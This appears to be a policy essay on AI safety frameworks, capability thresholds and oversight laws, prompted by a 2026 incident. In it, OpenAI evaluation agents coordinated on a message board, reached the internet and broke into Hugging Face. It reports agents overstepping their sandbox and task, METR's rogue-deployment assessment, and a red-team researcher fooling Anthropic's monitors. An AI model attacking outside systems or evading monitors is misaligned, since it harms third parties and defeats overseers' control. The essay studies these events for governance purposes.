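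Other failures had little to do with expectations. In late May, more than seven weeks before the alert of 19 July, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the Artifactory outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Even on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

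The test scores would not have alerted a leader to the attacks on Hugging Face either, though these were the most important thing the evaluation revealed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already found the string of text that counted as the answer, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the marking also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the continued attacks did not raise their scores.

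The agents' conduct also looks much like OpenAI's definition of Critical. A model qualifies if it can carry out novel cyberattacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concludes that the agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The match is uncertain because many agents pooled their work, some used an enormous amount of computing time, and they relied partly on credentials that other people had exposed. The capability was a surprise in form as well as timing, because it came from agents working together. If a group can do what one agent can't, a developer that applies the threshold to a single agent's test results will recognize late that it has been crossed.

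### What made OpenAI slow down

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from expert opinion and several days of tests that Astra might be at the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

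On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Its explanations differed slightly. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from the same day, lists the incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in the company's research as causes.

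The incident led OpenAI to shut down ExploitGym on 20 July and to stop all work on IM1 on 25 July, well before it announced anything about Astra. Tests led to the finding of 7 August and the restrictions on Astra. Both the incident and the tests seem to have led to the training pause and the revision of the framework. No one can know whether the tests alone would have led to a pause of the same length, because OpenAI's staff read Astra's results less than three weeks after learning what an earlier model had done.

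The company then kept testing. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but its training data might have included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped from a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

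OpenAI had reason to suspect that the perfect score was contaminated, and it paid for a second test with different weaknesses. A developer that expected no dangerous capabilities could have dismissed the score for the same reason and stopped testing. This is probably the clearest example in the record of a leader's expectations affecting what happens after a positive result.

### Whether the trigger worked

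The designers of capability-triggered commitments hoped for much of this. OpenAI went public within a day of deciding it could not rule out the capability, 25 days before it said that Astra had it. It delayed an important product while competing with Anthropic and Google. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing the release of one of its models over cyber risks.

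It also went against a prediction by Karnofsky, who wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down by a significant amount on its own because of such a policy. He could fairly reply that two weeks is not a significant amount, and that OpenAI was also responding to a break-in.

But the agents had broken into Hugging Face 27 days before OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and 52 days before it declared the threshold met. Declaring this earlier would not have protected Hugging Face, because the declaration concerned a different model. Rules such as monitoring every evaluation and isolating it properly might have protected it, but only if they had applied to IM1, which OpenAI never intended to release.

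The delay was also nearly over when OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September. It had restarted its large training run four days earlier, on 28 August, and in the post announcing the rating it also said it believed the safeguards were good enough for release. The kinder reading, which is probably also the better one, is that OpenAI had been treating Astra as Critical since 7 August, so the formal declaration changed little. A critic could say that OpenAI declared the threshold met once doing so would no longer disrupt its plans much.

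Either way, OpenAI judged its own safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Requests that Astra didn't refuse still faced further filters. OpenAI also built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI modelled this test on the July incident, so the result is better evidence that Astra would not repeat that incident than that it would behave well in an unfamiliar situation.

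Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted access to the most advanced cyber tools and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI accepted the risk of inconveniencing paying customers, so the safeguards were more than a formality.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Separately, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

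One of the new rules depends less on anyone's expectations than the old thresholds did. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. The rule applies even if nobody has found a dangerous capability. Someone still has to judge whether a model is as capable as Sol, but ordinary benchmarks give a fair idea of that.

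OpenAI estimates that monitoring costs roughly 20% as much as the inference computing it covers, which is the computing a model uses while it works. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on inference, so monitoring costs $20 million. Even if monitoring prevented every incident, a leader who put the yearly chance of one at 1% would think it worth buying only if they expected an incident to cost more than $2 billion. At 10%, the figure is $200 million. A leader who doubts the danger would probably not adopt this rule voluntarily, even though it would work well at their company.

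### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had already given up the kind of promise that OpenAI was trying to keep. Version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, removed the first version's commitment to pause and turned the required safeguards for each threshold into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself now publishes Risk Reports on the current level of risk and a Roadmap of safety goals that it intends to meet but may revise.

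Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His first reason is that Anthropic could not realistically put the next set of safeguards in place in time. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers at that point, and RAND had written that the highest level of such security was not yet possible. Karnofsky saw no way to reach the required security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar.

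He also thinks a pause by one company would achieve little, because most people would take it for a false alarm and some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity. The new policy makes a related argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

His other reason is that people across the company worked urgently towards the ASL-3 goals, which were ambitious but achievable. They lost that urgency because the next goals were so daunting, and the threat of a pause put pressure on staff to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He compares the effect of the goals to a five-kilometre race, which he runs faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record.

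These reasons all follow from expecting the danger, not from doubting it. If a long pause would cost $10 billion, the promise to pause has an expected cost of $100 million to a leader who puts the chance of the capability at 1%, and $5 billion to one who puts it at 50%. A worried company therefore has a much stronger reason to rewrite a strict promise than a doubtful one, which can leave it in place for years because it never seems likely to matter.

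Karnofsky tries to answer many of the critics' objections to the change. The most basic is that companies will be tempted to do the wrong thing when it counts, so their promises should be as rigid as possible. He partly accepts this, but replies that the field changes quickly and that a rigid promise can bind a company to something that turns out to be bad for safety. This is true of detailed technical requirements, such as a particular defence against theft. His reply is less convincing for a general promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate, because such a promise leaves the company free to choose the safeguards.

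Another objection is that Anthropic, by moving first, gave other companies permission to lower their standards. Karnofsky thinks their safety promises were doing little good, because companies that cared about safety would distort their planning to keep them and the rest would drop them as soon as they mattered. OpenAI's conduct in August suggests that his view was too pessimistic, at least for a short pause following a recent break-in.

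Others ask why Anthropic did not wait and use an escape clause like the one suggested in METR's original 2023 proposal. Under that clause, a developer could continue scaling if other companies' risks were unacceptably high and it had exhausted its other options, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky doubts that such an announcement would alarm anyone in the current political climate. He also thinks staff would have struggled to work with a realistic Roadmap and an unrealistic policy at the same time.

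Version 3 keeps part of this idea. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The critics still have a point, because under the old clause Anthropic would have had to break a visible promise to go ahead, and Version 3 contains no such promise. Habryka, who thinks the whole strategy of conditional promises was a mistake, would say the old promise was never worth much.

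The two companies soon made different choices about pausing. Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In mid-August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. That week OpenAI, which still had a promise to pause, described the pause it had taken. This contrast is what one would expect if the promise had made the difference, but it doesn't prove that it did, because the incidents and models also differed.

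Version 3 would suit a developer that doubts the danger. It requires Risk Reports and a Roadmap, but Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the text forces either to be good. He hopes that outsiders will compare different companies' reports and shame companies into improving weak ones. That could work on a company that wants a reputation for safety, but a company whose leaders think the subject is overblown could publish a short, superficial report each year and not mind comparing badly.

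### OpenAI's rewrite and its clause about rivals

OpenAI announced the revision of its framework on 18 August, 11 days after it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the top level. The timing looks bad, since the company will write the new rules knowing which of its models they would apply to. But some of the evidence for the revision doesn't depend on how Astra scored on ExploitBench. The break-in had shown that an internal research model could do serious harm during testing.

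OpenAI says it aims to cover training as well as deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. This at least addresses the gap that IM1 exposed, because a research model has to meet some rules before anyone considers selling it. It matters more whether the rewritten framework will still require OpenAI to stop at a threshold.

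OpenAI's current framework already lets it weaken its safeguards in response to rivals' releases. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI added this clause in April 2025. Before using it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, and it must stay more protective than the rival without meaningfully raising overall risk.

These conditions are weaker than they look. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of requests for help with an attack, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 40%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be clearly more protective. It could also plausibly argue that overall risk had barely changed, because attackers would use the rival's model anyway. A third company could make the same argument about its own safeguards. Each step would add little risk by itself, but the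 industry would end up with much less protection.

The clause also lets a developer that expects no danger influence other developers. If it tests a capable model lightly and mistakenly releases it without safeguards, a more worried competitor can use that release as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

OpenAI did not cite the clause in its announcements about Astra, and strengthened its safeguards instead. It had no obvious reason to use the clause, since it described Astra's abilities as a significant advance. That may change, because OpenAI predicted in its August account of the break-in that many models from other developers, including open ones, would soon be able to do what its agents had done.

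## Whether outside checks remove the dependence on the developer's own view

Self-assessed triggers are older than AI safety frameworks. Since 2007, many large banks have given regulators their own estimates of how risky their loans are, knowing that higher estimates would cost them money. They lend to so many firms that researchers can compare those estimates with how the loans turned out. Nobody has similar statistics for AI companies, and outsiders have only recently begun to make some of the decisions that the companies used to make themselves.

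### Banks that measured their own risk

Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under rules that Germany adopted in 2007, large banks could calculate their required capital from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default within a year. Lower estimates reduced the requirement. Supervisors had to approve a bank's risk models before it could use them for this.

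The supervisors gave their approval in stages. While a bank waited for approval on one group of loans, its estimates for those loans did not affect its capital requirement. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year, one that affected capital and one that did not. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

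If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, or roughly €80 billion instead of €46 billion. The bias was larger at banks that were short of capital and where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. The banks also seem to have known that the loans whose risk they understated were riskier than they reported, because they charged higher interest on them.

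It is less clear that anyone deliberately changed an estimate. When an existing loan moved into the new system, its estimate did not change significantly. The error came mainly from new loans. By 2010, the underestimate was about one percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that the reform made the banks' models less accurate by changing the banks' incentives. Supervisors had approved all of these models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

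Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared different banks' estimates of the same borrower's risk, using syndicated loans, which several banks share. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. An earlier version of the paper found gaps of up to one percentage point in the estimated chance of default. A gap that large could raise a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third, for example from 9% to 12%.

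Some of the disagreement between banks appears to be honest. A Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks that rated the same loans also found large differences in their default estimates, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently above or consistently below the median.

A trigger can also fail because a crisis comes before the trigger is reached, as has happened with bank bonds. Some bank bonds lose their value or turn into shares if the bank's core capital falls below a set percentage of its risk-weighted assets, usually 7% or 5.125%. Spain's Banco Popular had last reported about 10% when European authorities declared it failing in June 2017 and sold it for one euro. Credit Suisse reported about 14% at the end of 2022, and the Swiss authorities had to arrange its rescue the following March. Neither bank had reached its trigger, so the authorities wiped out the bonds by order.

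Banco Popular's capital ratio depended partly on how the bank valued its property loans, and a valuation for the European authorities put the whole bank at about minus €2 billion. Credit Suisse's ratio may well have been accurate, but customers withdrew their money anyway, which a capital ratio doesn't measure. An AI threshold can likewise miss the danger if it describes one agent's abilities and the harm comes from many agents working together, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

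The banking evidence applies to AI in some respects. It shows that assessors tend to report low risk when reporting high risk would hurt them, that more discretion makes this worse, and that outside approval of their method doesn't eliminate the bias. Plosser and Santos also found the most bias where loans were opaque, and dangerous capabilities are at least as opaque as loans.

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI. Banks see thousands of defaults, so anyone can eventually check their estimates, but checking estimates of AI catastrophe the same way would require many catastrophes. The interest rates also suggest that the banks were responding to incentives rather than sincere doubt, since a banker who thought a borrower was safe would have charged less. To separate the two motives at an AI company, an outsider would need a decision like setting the interest rate, in which the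 company risks its own money on the same judgement. For example, a company might report that its model has no dangerous hacking ability but refuse to give it access to the company's own servers.

### What the law now fixes

Three sets of rules cover most of the leading developers. New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shares much of its wording with California's, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, developers can use the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but the Act's duties apply either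 way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the capability thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer, with a written justification |
| Regular deadlines | Summary of internal-use risk every three months, or on a schedule the developer specifies | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Review of the framework at least every 12 months |
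| Outside testing | Developer reports how much there was | Developer reports how much there was | Required, with two exemptions |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on severity, sometimes 2 days |
| Forecast of the next risk tier | No | No | Yes |

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended the principle "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies are supposed to check what the companies say.

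So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. Companies must follow their own frameworks, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to find out whether they do. It would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but they agree that California needs to strengthen its means of evaluating models. They also list basic questions that the state still has to settle, such as which companies to cover and how detailed a framework must be. Several people who worked on their report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the companies' reports.

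A developer that doubts its models will become dangerous can comply with SB 53 without changing its views much. It has to describe the thresholds it uses, but it chooses them. If it loosens its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can explain the change after making it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties.

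The law prohibits a company from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless the statement was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A leader who, after an afternoon of plain prompting, honestly reports that a model is harmless has met the good-faith condition but may have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. A court can therefore examine the quality of a test, but only after someone has brought a case.

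### Computing power as a trigger

A duty triggered by the amount of computation used in training applies whatever a company's leaders expect. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that only a few models exceeded. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

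The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A company that thinks its model is an exception has to convince the Commission. This is close to a rule-out standard with an outside judge, which neither state has.

A compute trigger determines whether a developer has duties, but not how hard it must test or what counts as crossing a capability threshold. The EU Code goes somewhat further by requiring signatories to assess a fixed list of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A signatory can't leave out a category because its leaders find it implausible. OpenAI, for example, dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but a signatory must still consider manipulation.

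The usual objection to relying on compute is that it doesn't reflect improvements made after training. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, but this makes little difference for improvements that use little computation. If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and better tools then improve it as much as five times the computation would, it performs like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the total counted under the law barely changes.

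More efficient training is a bigger problem. The September run in which Magic overtook every open base model used roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixtieth of SB 53's threshold and a sixth of the European one. A threshold based on spending would not necessarily help. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year and $5 million on a single model. Magic's run cost about $4 million, which is below the single-model threshold.

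California's legislators wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. If efficiency improves threefold a year (an illustrative rate), a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁵ two years later, so even a one-year delay in updating the compute threshold would matter.

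### Tests and reports on fixed dates

A date is even harder to dispute than an amount of computation, so it is disappointing that few of the legal deadlines require a test for dangerous capabilities. SB 53 requires companies to review their frameworks once a year, which they can do without testing anything. The quarterly summary to the state covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that assessed the risk only in a short meeting could submit a summary of that meeting.

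California also lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, while New York requires its new office to agree to one. A leader who sees no danger would sincerely regard one report a year as reasonable, and in California could adopt that schedule without the state's agreement.

The EU Code comes closer to a real testing rule. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. During development, it must also run lighter tests at set trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute, development stage, inference compute, or the model's access to tools. The last two cover many of the capability gains that training compute does not reflect. However, the company chooses the trigger points and only has to describe and justify them. A developer that expected no dangerous capabilities and chose one light test a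 year would have to defend that choice to the EU's AI Office, which sees the unredacted framework.

Deadlines and compute triggers mostly affect whether a company runs a test. In the earlier illustrative chain, fixing that step alone raised the chance that a doubting developer's trigger would fire from 18% to 33%. The remaining steps depend on who does the testing and who interprets the result.

### Letting outsiders test

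An outside tester who doesn't share the leaders' doubts can put more effort into elicitation and has less reason to explain away a high score. Outside testing also adds a second chance of detection to the company's own. If an outsider has a 50% chance of finding and reporting the capability, independently of the company, the overall chance rises from 18% to 59%.

Of the three sets of rules, only the EU Code requires such tests. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can show either that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. The exemption for similar models is fair to a developer behind the frontier, because it relies on someone else's thorough test rather than the developer's opinion. But it also depends on an accurate comparison between the models, and Meta's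 estimates of the gap between two rival models changed a lot in ten weeks.

New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but later dropped it, while Illinois kept one. Under Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, the leading developers must undergo annual outside audits from 2028. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) supports the law but notes that auditors will check only whether a company has followed its own framework, not what its models can do or whether its safeguards are adequate. A developer that expects no dangerous capabilities could therefore set a high threshold, run a light test and pass every year. It could also promise only that it "may" consult experts, which leaves an auditor nothing to check. Industry groups opposed the requirement, arguing that there are no certified auditors or agreed methods yet, while Anthropic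 and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

The most ambitious outside review so far was voluntary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it robust against serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

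METR assessed whole companies at a point in time rather than single models before release, so this kind of review can cover internal models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

METR acknowledges that the pilot could do little to hold anyone to account. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise their own confidential information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and one reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

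Any company could also withdraw without public notice, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know which four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and withdrew. If 30% of companies have a serious problem and half of those withdraw because they expect the report to reveal it, only about 18% of the companies in the published report will have one.

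A leader who sincerely expects no dangerous capabilities should find outside testing attractive. METR takes no payment for this work, so the company mainly has to provide staff time and access, and the leader expects a clean result. Refusing or withdrawing would therefore give outsiders some evidence about how sincere the company's doubt was, but they lose that evidence if the company does so silently.

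### What outsiders have found

Outsiders have sometimes seen what a developer had missed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The weakness was somewhat less serious than this suggests, because the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. But Anthropic had missed it despite taking this danger seriously and building the monitors itself.

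In November, METR also read Anthropic's evidence on automated research less favourably than the company did, shortly before Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Hugging Face, the victim of the July intrusion, was the first to disclose it, several days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. No evaluator was involved, as Hugging Face could see for itself what was happening on its servers.

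All of these cases concern companies that worry about the danger and, in METR's case, invited the scrutiny. An Anthropic employee proposed the monitoring exercise. A developer that expects no danger has less reason to propose one, so the evidence that outsiders can help is weaker for such developers, even though they need the help more.

Even a cooperative company controls much of what outsiders learn. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, its confidence in the results depended partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Honest answers would still leave out any weakness that a company's leaders had never looked for.

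Outside evaluators can test a model without the developer's help if its weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models since 2023. METR carried out three of them with no involvement from the developer, all on Chinese models that anyone could download. A developer that expects no dangerous capabilities therefore can't prevent thorough outside testing if it releases its weights, whatever testing it did itself. The results come too late for it to recall the model, but they can still correct its expectations about the next one.

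Government institutes can supply similar evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots how models released since 2023 perform on simplified versions of AI research and self-replication, and on the more basic skills these require. A leader who expects progress to level off can compare that belief with results the company neither funded nor produced. These results make an expectation of no progress harder to defend to a board or a court, though they don't establish whether the company's latest model has crossed a threshold.

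### Incident reports

Incident reporting doesn't depend on a capability test, so it can help when a weak test has missed something. Whether it depends on the leaders' beliefs is determined by the wording of the law. California requires a company to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York's 72-hour deadline can also run from when the company learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If a company that doubts the danger has those facts but doesn't conclude that an incident occurred, it can miss New York's deadline while arguing that California's never began.

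Both states define a critical incident narrowly. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only under this last provision, if at all. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to do more to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

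The EU Code is better at catching early warnings. Signatories must reassess their frameworks if they have reasonable grounds to think them inadequate, such as a near miss involving their own models or similar ones. A developer that expects no dangerous capabilities may never see an incident of its own if it isn't monitoring for one, but another company's near miss can still oblige it to reassess. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists a two-day deadline for incidents that affect critical infrastructure.

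### Forecasts that outsiders can score

The Code also requires each signatory to estimate in writing, for each risk that has defined tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The signatory can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on other people's forecasts, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

A written estimate addresses a company's doubt about dangerous capabilities more directly than the other checks do. Outsiders can read what the company expects instead of guessing from how little it tests. A regulator could also ask whether the company's plans match its estimate, for example whether it will start building safeguards early enough.

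A regulator can also detect a pattern of underestimation by comparing estimates with outcomes. Suppose ten companies each give a 5% chance of reaching the next tier within a year, and three of them reach it. If the forecasts were sound and the cases independent, three or more would reach it only about 1% of the time. The cases would not be independent, because models improve together, but the regulator would still have good reason to stop relying on such forecasts.

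Scoring a developer's forecasts works only if an outsider also tests the models, or at least compares them with similar models that others have tested properly. The company defines the capability tiers and usually runs the test that shows whether a model has reached one. A leader who predicts that no model will reach a tier for five years, and then tests lightly, will probably find that none has. The forecast would then get an excellent score because of the same light testing that made it dangerous.

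The public may not see the estimates either. Companies give the AI Office their full frameworks, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where this is needed to reduce risk. Researchers could compare companies' expectations much better if the estimates were public. A date range for a risk tier reveals little about how to build a model, although it might reveal something about a company's release plans.

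### Developers that are right to doubt

Some developers that expect no dangerous capabilities will be right, and fixed duties make them pay for tests that find nothing. This burden is heavier for small companies. If a thorough round of tests costs $10 million and a company needs two a year, testing takes 4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.1% at one with $20 billion. This is a decent argument for the revenue threshold in SB 53. But the threshold also exempts a small company that could build a dangerous model with an efficient method, so legislators have to weigh the burden on harmless start-ups against the risk of missing a dangerous one.

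Some harmless models will set off alarms, which adds to the cost of testing. With the earlier illustrative figures for a thorough test, false alarms would cost a developer that is right to expect no dangerous capabilities as much, on average, as it spends on the tests. A second, independent test after each alarm would remove most of the cost of false alarms. That seems a better remedy than exempting companies because their leaders are confident.

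AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A fixed test can indeed go out of date within a year, as many benchmarks have. But a legislator can set the date of a test and who judges it without fixing its content. Those are the parts that a developer's doubts about dangerous capabilities distort most easily, and neither goes out of date when models improve.

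### The proposals before Congress

Federal law could move more of these decisions outside the company. In June, OpenAI proposed writing the state laws into federal law, overriding the states and strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates models (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft the same week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December, none of which is law: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would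 require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the company would no longer have the final word on whether the model is safe to release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, which could also reduce the leaders' influence over elicitation, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The company would still decide whether to test, but one that doubted the danger would have more to lose if it were wrong. In the earlier example, a company that expected to bear a hundredth of the damage had reason to buy a thorough test only if it put the probability of danger above 1.1%. If the law raised its share to a tenth, the threshold would fall to 0.11%, and a leader who put the probability at 0.5% would have a commercial reason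 to pay for the test. Liability would have less effect on a company that would go bankrupt long before it had covered a tenth of the damage, because it has less to lose than the calculation assumes.
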